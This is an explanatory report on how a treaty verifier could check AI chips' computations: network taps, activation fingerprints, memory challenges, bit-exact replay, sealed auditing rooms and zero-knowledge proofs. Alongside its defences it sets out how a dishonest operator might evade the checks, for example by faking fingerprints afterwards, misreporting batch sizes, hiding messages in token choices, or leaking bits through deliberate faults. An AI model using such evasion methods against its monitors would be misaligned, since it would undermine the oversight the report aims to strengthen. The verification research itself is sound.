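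Identifying individual chips would probably require a secret key in each one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme in which trusted servers at known locations send a message to a chip and time its signed reply. Because signals take time to travel, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This would help a government find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what they ran. It would also rely on chip keys, which Cankaya's design is meant to avoid.

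### Identity

Tokens alone may not identify a computation, since a large model and a compressed copy of it will both answer "4" when asked for two plus two. As extra evidence, Cankaya suggests a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. A good choice is the activation in the last layer at the last token of a long text. It depends on the weights, the earlier text and the rounding at each step, so almost any change to the computation will alter it. The operator can save a hash of this activation, which takes very little space.

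A hash works only if the auditor can reproduce the activation exactly, because one wrong bit changes it completely. A projection allows for small differences. In the method proposed in *DiFR* (2025), the operator and the verifier use a shared random seed to create the same matrix P, which has k rows and D columns. If the activation a is a list of D numbers, the fingerprint is

f = P × a,

a list of only k numbers, where k is much smaller than D. With D = 4,000 and k = 10, for example, the fingerprint would be 400 times shorter than the activation. The verifier later repeats the forward pass, calculates its own fingerprint, and checks whether the two are close enough.

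*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a matching fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a forward pass through the model. A dishonest operator could produce the text in some other way, run it through the approved model afterwards, and save the fingerprints from that run. Checking how the tokens were chosen would make this harder, as would requiring the operator to commit to each fingerprint as the answer leaves, for instance by sending the fingerprint out through the tap. The fingerprints would not show what the pod was doing when the answer left if the operator could add them to the manifest a week later.

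Another difficulty is that separate runs can leave identical fingerprints. If two customers send the same prompt under the same conditions, and the software always picks the most likely token, the tokens and activations will match exactly, and so will the fingerprints. Cankaya proposes that the verifier could send a new random number, called a nonce, for each run, to be used in calculating the projection. The fingerprints would then differ.

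This makes the records distinct but doesn't prove that there were two runs. An operator who kept the activation from the first run could instantly combine it with the second number and claim to have done the work twice, leaving the chips free to do something else. The verifier could prevent this by putting the fresh number in the prompt, so that the model has to process it, but that might change the customer's answer.

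The record also has to show which tokens shared a forward pass. Pods usually process several requests together in a batch, so a single pass might produce the next token in each of 64 answers. The tap would record 64 tokens leaving, but not that they came from one pass. The manifest therefore has to list the batch's contents or record its size, which takes one extra number per pass.

### Memory challenges

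Cankaya proposes memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. The verifier's equipment would request a randomly chosen piece of data, such as a few bytes from the middle of a model's weights, from a server that supposedly holds it, and would time the reply. Like the tap, the equipment would hash the reply so that the auditing environment could check it later without the verifier reading the weights.

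A server can read its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, even over a very fast network. If we ignore the fixed delay between the server and the verifier's equipment, a limit of 600 nanoseconds would accept a local answer and reject a remote one. On a carefully tuned connection, random variation in timing can stay within 80 nanoseconds 99.9% of the time, so the difference should be easy to measure.

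The equipment has to be very close to the server. Each network switch in between adds timing variation, and with enough of them the verifier could no longer tell neighbouring servers apart. Equipping every server would be much more expensive than putting one tap on each pod. The operator might also copy the data into the right server just before a challenge, so the challenges have to be unpredictable and, ideally, cover so much data that the server has no room for anything else.

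When the working paper appeared in 2026, Cankaya knew of no experiment that had used timing over a network to tell one server's memory from another's. No later experiment seems to have done so either.

The closest experiment, by Monfared and colleagues, compared two kinds of memory attached to the same AI chip. They filled part of the chip's own fast memory with random data and, at random times, sent a number that the chip had to combine with that data in a long calculation. If the operator had moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for other work, the chip would have to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the connection's speed, so fetching one gigabyte at 25 gigabytes per second would add 40 milliseconds, which is long enough to notice even from far away. Monfared and colleagues concluded that such delays can reveal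 meaningful patterns in how a chip is used. They did not test whether the data had moved to another server.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a timed memory check on a small computer, using a link whose delays varied by several microseconds, which is more than the difference between local and remote memory in Cankaya's estimate. The experimenters compensated by repeating the memory access until a statistical test could separate honest replies from dishonest ones. The same approach might work between servers, but each challenge would take longer.

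samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a 2026 post for Amodo Design, describes challenges on a Raspberry Pi and on Nvidia H200 chips. The aim was to prove that memory had been erased, and the calculations allowed a full millisecond for a reply. That was a sensible margin for the purpose, but it is 500 to 1,000 times as long as a neighbouring server would need to supply the data.

Even if someone demonstrates the method between servers, it will show only where data was at a given moment. A server could hold an approved model's weights without using them. To show that a forward pass probably took place on the server, a verifier would have to combine memory challenges with the recorded traffic and replay.

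### A proof that does not depend on the machine

Some verification methods do not identify the machine that ran the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay for a particular AI model and want to know that they are getting it. The company publishes a commitment to its model and supplies a cryptographic proof with each answer, without revealing the weights. The proof shows that the company holds a trace (a record of the intermediate steps) that is consistent with the committed model and leads to the answer. Song writes that the statement being proved is "not about which GPU executed what".

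This is enough for a customer. Song argues that producing a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as running the model honestly, so a company could not save money that way. The customer can also include a fresh random number in the request, which stops the company from passing off an old answer as a new one.

A treaty verifier also needs to know where and when a forward pass ran. Suppose a state declares that a pod spent all of Tuesday answering customers' questions. The state could produce the answers and valid proofs on different chips and use the declared pod for secret training. Network taps could help by recording what left the pod on Tuesday, while the proofs would give stronger evidence of which model produced the answers.

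### How finely a pass can be attributed

With the complete system, the verifier could conclude that the customer's contract summary left a particular pod, and that each token or small bundle of tokens crossed the boundary within a window of perhaps 10 to 300 milliseconds. If the operator had committed to an activation fingerprint at the time, and a replay reproduced it, the verifier could also conclude that the summary was consistent with a specific set of weights, a type of chip, a software version and a batch size. The verifier could not tell which of the pod's several hundred chips had done the work. It also could not be sure that the computation had happened just before the summary left, unless the prompt included a fresh number.

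Passes that send nothing out of the pod are harder to attribute. Many models produce long chains of reasoning that the customer never receives. If those tokens stay inside the pod, the tap doesn't record them, and the verifier has to infer them from the operator's manifest and a replay. Training is harder still, because it can process billions of tokens before anything leaves the pod. Cankaya notes that a pod for training might have to be as large as the whole cluster, in which case a tap at its edge could tie a pass only to the cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster internal links.

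Cankaya's claim of unique attribution is therefore too strong if "hardware" means an individual chip and "time" means the moment of computation, but it is reasonable for inference if "hardware" means a pod and "time" means a short interval during which the answer left. Even the weaker claim depends on a truthful manifest, which the verifier can test only by rerunning some of the declared computations.

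## Can an auditor reproduce a computation exactly?

Rerunning a declared computation works best as a test when an honest rerun gives exactly the original result, but often it doesn't. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

If auditors have to accept results that match only approximately, a dishonest operator can blame small discrepancies on the hardware. The operator could then hide messages in the choice of tokens, or run undeclared work alongside the declared work.

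### Why the order of addition matters

A replay can differ from the original because computers round after each addition. The 16-bit format FP16 can hold 65,504, but near that size it can hold only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the effect by adding the same three numbers in two ways:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

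In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

A single value in a large model is often the sum of thousands of products, and the chip's design partly determines the order in which it adds them. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's A100 adds the first eight of 16 products to a running total and then the other eight, while the newer H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose the first two products are 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, the ninth is 0.125, and the rest are zero. The A100 would cancel the two large numbers before adding the small one, and return 0.125. The H100 would line up all the products against the largest, cut off the digits that didn't fit, and return 0.

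Software determines the rest of the order. A program that carries out one operation on a chip is called a kernel, and Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for multiplying matrices. It chooses among them partly by the size of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Some kernels split a long sum among different parts of the chip and combine the partial sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for running language models, and the model gave different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

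Most rounding differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks. The rest of the answer depends on that choice.

### Random results and repeatable ones

Some kernels are nondeterministic because they use atomic addition, which lets many parts of the chip add their partial sums to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory delays, temperature and clock speed, so two runs on the same chip can round differently. An auditor has no practical way to reconstruct the order afterwards.

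Other kernels add in a fixed order. Their results may change with the chip, the software or the batch size, but the same conditions always give the same bits. An auditor who knows the conditions can reproduce these results exactly.

In the June 2026 paper on bit-exact verification, Cankaya tested which kind is more common. The experiments ran unmodified versions of two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia chips, without any settings that enforce repeatability. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families and stored their weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya made the model follow the same text in every condition compared, so that one changed token could not alter everything after it.

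Under fixed conditions, almost every model gave bit-for-bit identical results. In one test, ten runs on each of seven Nvidia products showed no variation. The H100 and H200 also matched each other because they share the same arithmetic circuits, but the A100 and H100 did not match. The number of other requests in a batch could affect an answer, except when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The contents of those requests never affected it.

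The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Qwen3-8B, compressed with the GPTQ method, gave repeatable results when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM switched to the exllama kernel, whose source code contained atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. The same model compressed with another method, AWQ, gave repeatable results. Kimi-K2-Thinking also gave varying results, which Cankaya traced to the step that unpacks its 4-bit weights.

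These results cover open models and public software. The largest developers also write their own kernels, and some of those may use atomic additions, which Cankaya's design would require operators to avoid.

### Reproducing a chip's arithmetic on a CPU

An auditor could replay a computation on the same type of chip, but might not trust that chip. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts every rounding step. It imitates the way tensor cores align products and cut off digits. Nvidia's chips approximate exponentials and similar functions with built-in tables, so Cankaya ran every possible input through the chips and recorded the outputs. Because cuBLAS is proprietary, Cankaya queried it to catalogue the kernels it uses for different matrix sizes.

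The test model was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights in 36 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For a 4,000-token text on an A100, the emulator matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in an attention block. It matched the feed-forward block on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It reproduced a full pass through all 36 layers on the A100.

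The emulator has to imitate the same kernel that the GPU ran. In one comparison on an L40, it imitated a different kernel from the one cuBLAS had used, and 71% of the values at one step differed, typically by one or two units in the last place. Cankaya also found a mismatch that the catalogue did not fix. For a 100-token text on the H100, cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator could not reproduce, and 37.9% of the values at one step were wrong. The problem disappeared at 250 tokens.

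Qwen3-4B is simpler and much smaller than a frontier model. Most frontier models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kinds of arithmetic, but did not emulate the model.

*Hawkeye*, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, provides further evidence that matrix multiplication is predictable. Badash and colleagues fed tensor cores small matrices, each designed to reveal one property of the hardware, such as the order in which it adds numbers or how it handles digits that do not fit. They then wrote CPU simulators, whose results matched the chips' on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The simulators cover three generations of Nvidia chips and both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. An auditor could use them to detect even a one-bit error in a matrix multiplication,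 but *Hawkeye* does not cover attention or complete models.

### What the operator has to record

Cankaya concludes that an auditor can reproduce inference exactly if no kernel uses atomic additions on fractional numbers and the operator records five facts:

1. The type of chip.
2. The exact weights, in the number format the operator used.
3. How the operator divided the model among chips, both for reading the prompt and for producing the answer.
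4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. If a batch mixes requests still at the prompt stage with requests already producing answers, the operator also has to record each request's stage and length. To reproduce the chosen tokens as well as the model's scores, the auditor needs the sampling settings and the random seed.

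A dishonest operator might understate the batch size to hide an undeclared request. Cankaya tested whether an auditor would notice this when replaying A100 computations on an H100, without emulation. A false batch size produced a difference only about 1.08 times the normal difference between the two chips, which was too small for the auditor to detect. To check batch size, an auditor therefore needs either the original type of chip or an accurate emulation of it. A false claim about how the weights were compressed produced a much larger difference, about 27 times the normal one.

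The auditor may also have to regenerate the answer token by token. Feeding the finished text through the model in one pass is much faster, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. But this changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and when Cankaya tried it on the A100, Cankaya again could not detect a false batch size.

### The cost of replay

A forward pass takes about two operations per active weight for each token. (In a mixture of experts, the active weights are those a token actually passes through.) Cankaya's smaller example is a daily sample of 3,200 requests, each with about 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, run on a model with 100 billion active weights:

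2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations.

About three large server CPUs could do this in a day. The sample would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one request in a thousand, however large the data centre. Cankaya's most demanding example, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would take about 275 CPUs. Imitating the chip's order of addition would probably take at least ten times as many CPUs, which means at least 30 in the first case and 2,750 in the second.

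The upper figure is probably too low, because it seems to assume that the CPUs always run at peak speed. At the 60% utilisation used for the lower figure, the larger audit would take about 460 CPUs before the tenfold increase. The formula also omits the part of attention that takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. By Cankaya's rule of thumb, this part would take as much computation as the feed-forward blocks at about 24,000 tokens in a conventional model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers.

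The tenfold overhead is only an estimate. Badash and colleagues' simulator took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, or roughly 2.7 billion operations per second. At that speed, even the smaller audit would need about 16,000 M4 Pros. They had not optimised their code, and a large server CPU is much faster, but an affordable audit would still need far more efficient software. It would be cheaper to replay most samples on AI chips and use the emulator only to settle disputes.

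### Kernels that ignore the batch

Operators could instead use batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch or on its position among them. The auditor would then not need to know the batch size to reproduce an answer.

Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels in 2025, and according to Cankaya they reduced throughput by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56% when a single request for repeatable answers forced the whole batch through slower kernels.

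Later systems have reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference with minimal overhead. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS and mostly stopped splitting long sums. For attention, it wrote one kernel that handles a text on a single part of the chip and another that spreads it over several parts but adds in the same order. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels but stopped the software from choosing among them based on the batch. Each token took 4% to 17% longer than with standard settings, whereas the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to response times.

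With batch-invariant kernels, a verifier can't infer the batch size from the output. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose output depends on whatever property the verifier wants to check.

### Accepting small differences

Designers of commercial verification systems disagree about whether to aim for exact replay. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls it infeasible and accepts deviations within a limit. *EigenAI* (2026) describes even small variations as "catastrophic", because it settles disputes by checking whether two outputs are identical. Cankaya's experiments suggest that exact replay of inference is more feasible than *IMMACULATE* claims when the software and chips are known. But a system that accepts small differences can work on different hardware and without a full record of the original run's conditions.

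*DiFR* does this by sharing a random seed. Language-model software commonly adds random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same noise, so any disagreement must come from the model's scores. More than 98% of tokens matched in *DiFR*'s tests. When a token doesn't match, the auditor calculates

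difference = highest total − total of the operator's token.

Suppose the auditor's highest total is 7.33, for "big", but the operator's token was "large", whose total is 7.31. The 0.02 difference is probably due to rounding. If the total for "large" were only 4.10, rounding would be an unlikely explanation. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

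With this method, *DiFR* almost perfectly distinguished 4-bit weights from the declared 16-bit weights within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If honest operators may use several types of chip, the auditor has to accept larger differences, which can hide small violations. For one model, the standard test then missed an increase from 1.0 to 1.1 in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. *DiFR* also proposes activation fingerprints, which detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

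*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations. The auditor feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, up to 100 times as fast as the original run, and checks whether the largest values are close enough to the recorded ones. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, *DiFR* found that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold for all models failed to detect smaller changes, such as some forms of compression.

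*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate error tolerance for each operation in a model. If two parties disagree about a result, they divide the computation into parts, find the first part where their results differ by more than the tolerance, and divide that part again. With ten parts per round, they can find the disputed operation among 1,000 in three rounds. Yao and colleagues calculated theoretical limits from worst-case rounding errors, and also set limits from errors measured on four types of chip. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times as strict as the theoretical ones. They then tried to change a model's answer by adding errors within the limits. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded against the theoretical ones.

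This protects a customer who wants the right answer well. But an operator who breaks a treaty may not want to change the answer, and could use the permitted errors to hide information or extra work. Methods with tolerances work well for detecting a substituted or heavily compressed model, while exact replay is better for checking that nothing else happened.

### Would exact replay slow honest work?

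One critic of Cankaya's design objected that exact replay requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, custom kernels and the data pipeline. Any update might break replay, so operators would have to freeze their software or keep testing it. The critic argued that the resulting slowdown would push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored chips. Yao and colleagues similarly argued that deterministic replay would mean giving up mature libraries and redesigning parallel sums by hand.

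Cankaya replied that inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that operators need to reveal very little intellectual property to make exact replay possible. The critic accepted the point for inference but not for training.

The experiments support Cankaya, since unmodified software ran at normal speed. Yao and colleagues' objection applies mainly to making different chips produce identical results, which Cankaya does not attempt. Operators could keep updating their software, but the auditor would have to be able to run every old version for as long as its records could be challenged. With weekly updates and a one-year challenge period, that would be about 50 versions. Operators would also have to bring their custom kernels into the auditing environment, and an emulator would have to imitate each one.

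### Training

Cankaya tested only inference, and training is harder to replay. After each forward pass, the computer works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change the weights. This backward pass often uses atomic additions, and the chips also have to combine their results over a network.

Training software can avoid atomic additions, but this usually makes it slower. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that deterministic mode slows the backward pass by 24% in FlashAttention-3 and 19% in FlashAttention-4, two widely used attention kernels. With *FoldAttention*'s own deterministic kernel, the time per training step for a model with 1 billion weights was within 0.5% of the time with non-deterministic kernels. Three training runs of 2,000 steps each ended with identical weights.

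Developers also have reasons to want repeatable training. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry. DeepSeek, which uses it to find faults, gives each part of the chip its own storage and then adds the partial totals in a fixed order, so the parts don't race to update the same total. Exact agreement between the software that trains a model and the software that generates its answers can also prevent failures in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Using a common training recipe, Xin and colleagues found that training collapsed with standard settings but remained stable when the two matched bit for bit.

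Even with deterministic software, an auditor can't check a training step in isolation, because each step starts from the result of the one before. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what the operator has to save at each checkpoint, including the weights, the running averages used to adjust them, the state of the random-number generator, and the position in the training schedule and the data. If the operator saves a checkpoint every ten steps, an auditor checking step 47 has to load the checkpoint from step 40 and replay seven steps.

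Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In their audits, replay exposed skipped updates and false reports about training progress. They also tried to save time by concentrating on steps where the operator's reports looked unusual. They measured the time an audit needed for at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Compared with choosing steps at random, targeting unusual reports took 49% and 67% less time in two tests with altered learning rates. It took 38% longer in a test with skipped updates, which looked normal in the reports.

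These were fine-tuning runs that adjusted a small add-on to an existing model. Training a frontier model from scratch would be much harder to audit. One step might process 60 million tokens, and training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion active weights, a step would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^19 operations, more than nine times as many as Cankaya's smaller daily audit of inference. The auditor would also have to reproduce the order in which thousands of chips combined their results. *ReplayAudit* also assumes that the auditor may read the model, its checkpoints and the training data, which rival states probably wouldn't allow.

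## How can confidential weights be checked without revealing them?

To replay a forward pass, an auditor needs the model's exact weights, the customer's prompt and details of the software, which are the secrets an operator most wants to keep from rivals. Cankaya's main plan is to let auditing computers read them inside a guarded room and to control everything that comes out. Alternatively, the operator could do the work itself, without a guarded room, and send the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result is right without revealing the data behind it. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical enough.

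### A challenge, step by step

Suppose the verifier decides in June to check the stretch of traffic that contains the customer's contract summary. All it knows is that the operator's public manifest calls this stretch an answer to a prompt. It sends the hashes into the auditing environment over a one-way link. The operator looks them up and delivers three things:

- the plaintext that matches the hashes, along with the prompt;
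- the entries in the private manifest that say what the plaintext is;
- the weights and the settings needed to repeat the computation, such as the chip type, software version and batch size.

The room contains at least three small computer clusters, each with its own air gap. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. They come from different supply chains and run different software. Optical splitters give all three the same input.

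Each cluster works alone. It hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the commitments made in March. It reassembles the packets into files and checks them against the manifest. It runs the model on the prompt and checks whether the output matches the recorded answer. Then it checks whether the work follows the agreement's rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.

Finally, the clusters compare their verdicts. If all three agree, a very short message leaves the room, and a splitter gives each side a copy. If the clusters found no violation, the message might repeat only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they found one, the message might list the hashes of the suspicious data. The two governments would then know which records are in dispute, but the verifier would not have read them.

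A challenge can also end before there is a verdict:

- The operator may fail to produce the data, or produce data that doesn't match the hashes. It has then failed the challenge outright.
- The replay may not reproduce the recorded answer. The operator may have declared false settings or run a different computation, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate.
- The clusters may disagree with one another. Nothing leaves the room, and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

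Cankaya does not specify how an investigation would work, since that is partly a political question.

Requiring all three clusters to agree protects both the operator and the verifier. If someone has tampered with the verifier's cluster, that cluster can't send out a false accusation or a coded message, because its output would differ from the others'. If the operator has rigged its own cluster, that cluster can stop the three from agreeing that a violation occurred, but it can't produce a clean verdict on its own. The third cluster helps show which of the other two is faulty, provided the third party isn't secretly working with either side.

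This protection weakens if the clusters share a flaw. Few companies make chips that can run a frontier model, so three independent clusters may be hard to assemble. The clusters don't all need the operator's type of chip, because software can imitate its rounding, but this slows each replay.

### Opening and holding the weights

The auditors also need to know that the weights they receive are the ones the operator declared. Under Cankaya's sample rules, developers would already have committed to every saved version of a model. Each cluster can hash the weights it receives and compare the result with that commitment.

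A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, so auditors may not want to hash the whole file for every challenge. A Merkle tree would let them check one piece at a time. The developer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. This root hash is the commitment. To show that a piece belongs to the file, the operator supplies the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level. With a million pieces, that takes about 20 hashes. Replaying a conventional model still requires every piece, but replaying a mixture-of-experts model requires only the parts that the tokens pass through.

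Keeping frequently audited models in the room would probably be easiest. The verifier's own computers would then hold complete copies of a rival's weights for months. The operator could never let the verifier take away a broken drive for repair, and the parties would have to agree on how to wipe or destroy the equipment at the end of its life.

### Controlling what leaves the room

A link that brings challenges in could also leak secrets. An optical isolator blocks most, but not all, light travelling in the wrong direction, so Cankaya proposes that the sending end have a laser but no receiver, and that the receiving end have no laser. The operator also attaches splitters on both sides of the isolator to check that no light is going backwards.

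The link that carries verdicts out can't be blocked in this way, so the operator checks the messages instead. The operator's own cluster has processed the same data, so the operator can predict the correct message and compare it with a copy of what the verifier's cluster sends. This works only if honest clusters always produce identical messages. Verdicts therefore can't be written in ordinary sentences, because two honest programs might word the same verdict differently, and a dishonest one could hide information in its choice of words.

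A correct message could still carry extra information in the brightness, wavelength or timing of the light. The operator's equipment therefore re-emits each verdict, as it does the hashes from the Secure Gateway Device, and the verifier's cluster checks a copy. The operator can also send verdicts in batches or at random times so that their timing reveals nothing.

The verifier may want to run a new screening program, but a malicious program could leak a customer's secrets by reporting them as its verdict. A small device can check that both the verifier and the operator have signed a program before any cluster runs it. Checking signatures is much simpler than checking what the program does, though the operator still has to study the program before signing.

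### A small computer directing a fast one

For the replay, Cankaya would give each party a small computer it trusts, the "instructor", and a fast AI chip it doesn't trust, the "executor". The instructor should be simple enough for its owner to prove mathematically that its logic is correct.

Suppose the operator claims that the contract summary produced a certain activation in the model's last layer. The verifier's instructor sends its executor the weights, tokens and settings, but withholds the claimed activation so that a compromised executor can't copy it. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claimed activation.

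This argument seems to have a gap, because the operator also supplies the inputs. The operator could hide the expected answer in a prompt, where a compromised executor could look for it. The weights are a less useful hiding place, since the operator committed to them before the answer existed. The verifier could make the attack harder by choosing executors whose supply chain the operator can't easily tamper with.

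Researchers have built some of the parts. Cankaya's closest example is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. SAFER PATH proposed splitting work among diverse untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether diversity protects against a shared flaw.

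### Why even a few bits matter

Stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights through a leak of 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. But the verifier's cluster can run programs, so it could search everything in the room for one valuable fact and leak only that. One bit is enough to reveal whether a rival trained its model on a particular dataset, and eight bits can identify one of 256 possible answers.

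This makes the auditing environment harder to protect than the servers it checks. The operator might smuggle the results of secret work out of the monitored servers, but a leak of a few bits per second is too slow for most such work. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits in total could matter in the auditing environment.

Confidential weights could be leaked through deliberate faults. Someone could program the verifier's cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever a certain secret fact is true. The other clusters would disagree, no message would leave, and the verifier would infer the fact from the missing message. Since equipment also fails occasionally by accident, the operator can't treat every fault as an attack. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a tolerable fault rate and investigate if the verifier's equipment exceeds it.

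Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit, but a fault may leak more than that. If the room handles 1,000 challenges a day and the fault budget is one, the cluster can convey about 10 bits by choosing which challenge to spoil. With ten faults it can convey about 78 bits. The parties could reduce the leak by releasing verdicts once a day and reporting only whether all the clusters had agreed on every challenge, but they would then have to find the faulty challenge inside the room.

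### A room in every facility, or a few shared ones

Cankaya recommends putting the auditing environment inside the operator's data centre, so that sensitive data never leaves the building. But a state with 50 data centres would then have 50 auditing environments to guard. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%.

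The alternative is to use a few shared rooms with much stronger protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, has the operator send challenged data to a verification facility. The data would then have to be encrypted in transit, which Cankaya's requirements are meant to avoid. A leak from a shared room could also expose data from many sites. Cankaya's working paper tentatively favours a room in each facility but does not settle the question.

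Both kinds of room have unsolved practical problems. Somebody's device has to send in the data before the splitters copy it. The computers also need electricity, and a power cable can carry hidden signals.

### Precedents from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurement in isolation and show inspectors only the conclusion.

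Cankaya cites two of these systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully, and displays only whether the object has passed. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

Systems such as CIVET are good precedents for releasing a minimal verdict from a sealed system, but weaker precedents for the computing inside it, because a radiation spectrum is a short list of numbers and CIVET's hardware is simple enough to inspect. An auditing environment would have to process terabytes of weights on chips that neither side can fully inspect, and run new programs whenever the rules changed. Cankaya therefore relies on comparing several computers, whereas CIVET could rely on one.

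### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid giving the verifier's computers any secrets to leak. It lets the operator show that it knows some secret data *w* for which

C(x, w) = y,

without the verifier learning anything about *w* that it could not have worked out from *x* and *y* alone. Everyone knows the computation C, which in this case is the model's forward pass. If the verifier is a customer, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *w* contains the weights and all the intermediate results.

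A proof can be much quicker to check than the computation itself. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a standard shortcut can check such a product without repeating it. Suppose an operator multiplies two matrices A and B, and claims that the result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and calculates both sides of

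A × (B × r) = (claimed result) × r.

Both sides give (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would have been (63, 145) and the claim would have failed. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a false result is very unlikely to pass if the verifier chooses the random numbers from a large enough range.

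In a zero-knowledge system, the operator first commits to the matrices. Software derives the random numbers by hashing the commitments, so the operator can't choose a false result to fit those numbers. The software also hides the values with random masks, so the verifier can check the equations without learning the matrices' entries.

These proof systems work with exact integers, whereas AI chips round their results. Designers usually convert the model into a version that uses only integers. The conversion changes some of the model's answers, so an honest operator that served the original model may be unable to prove the answers it gave. To avoid this, the operator could serve the integer version to customers, or the proof could reproduce the chip's rounding. Cankaya considers reproducing the rounding possible in principle but describes it as an open problem.

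### The cost of a proof

Proofs have become much faster to produce since 2024. That year, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens. At half its peak speed, the same chip could have run the pass in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. zkLLM hid the weights but not the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.

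*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM as covering only parts of the process and presents a system that proves every token of an answer. The system proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work across several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

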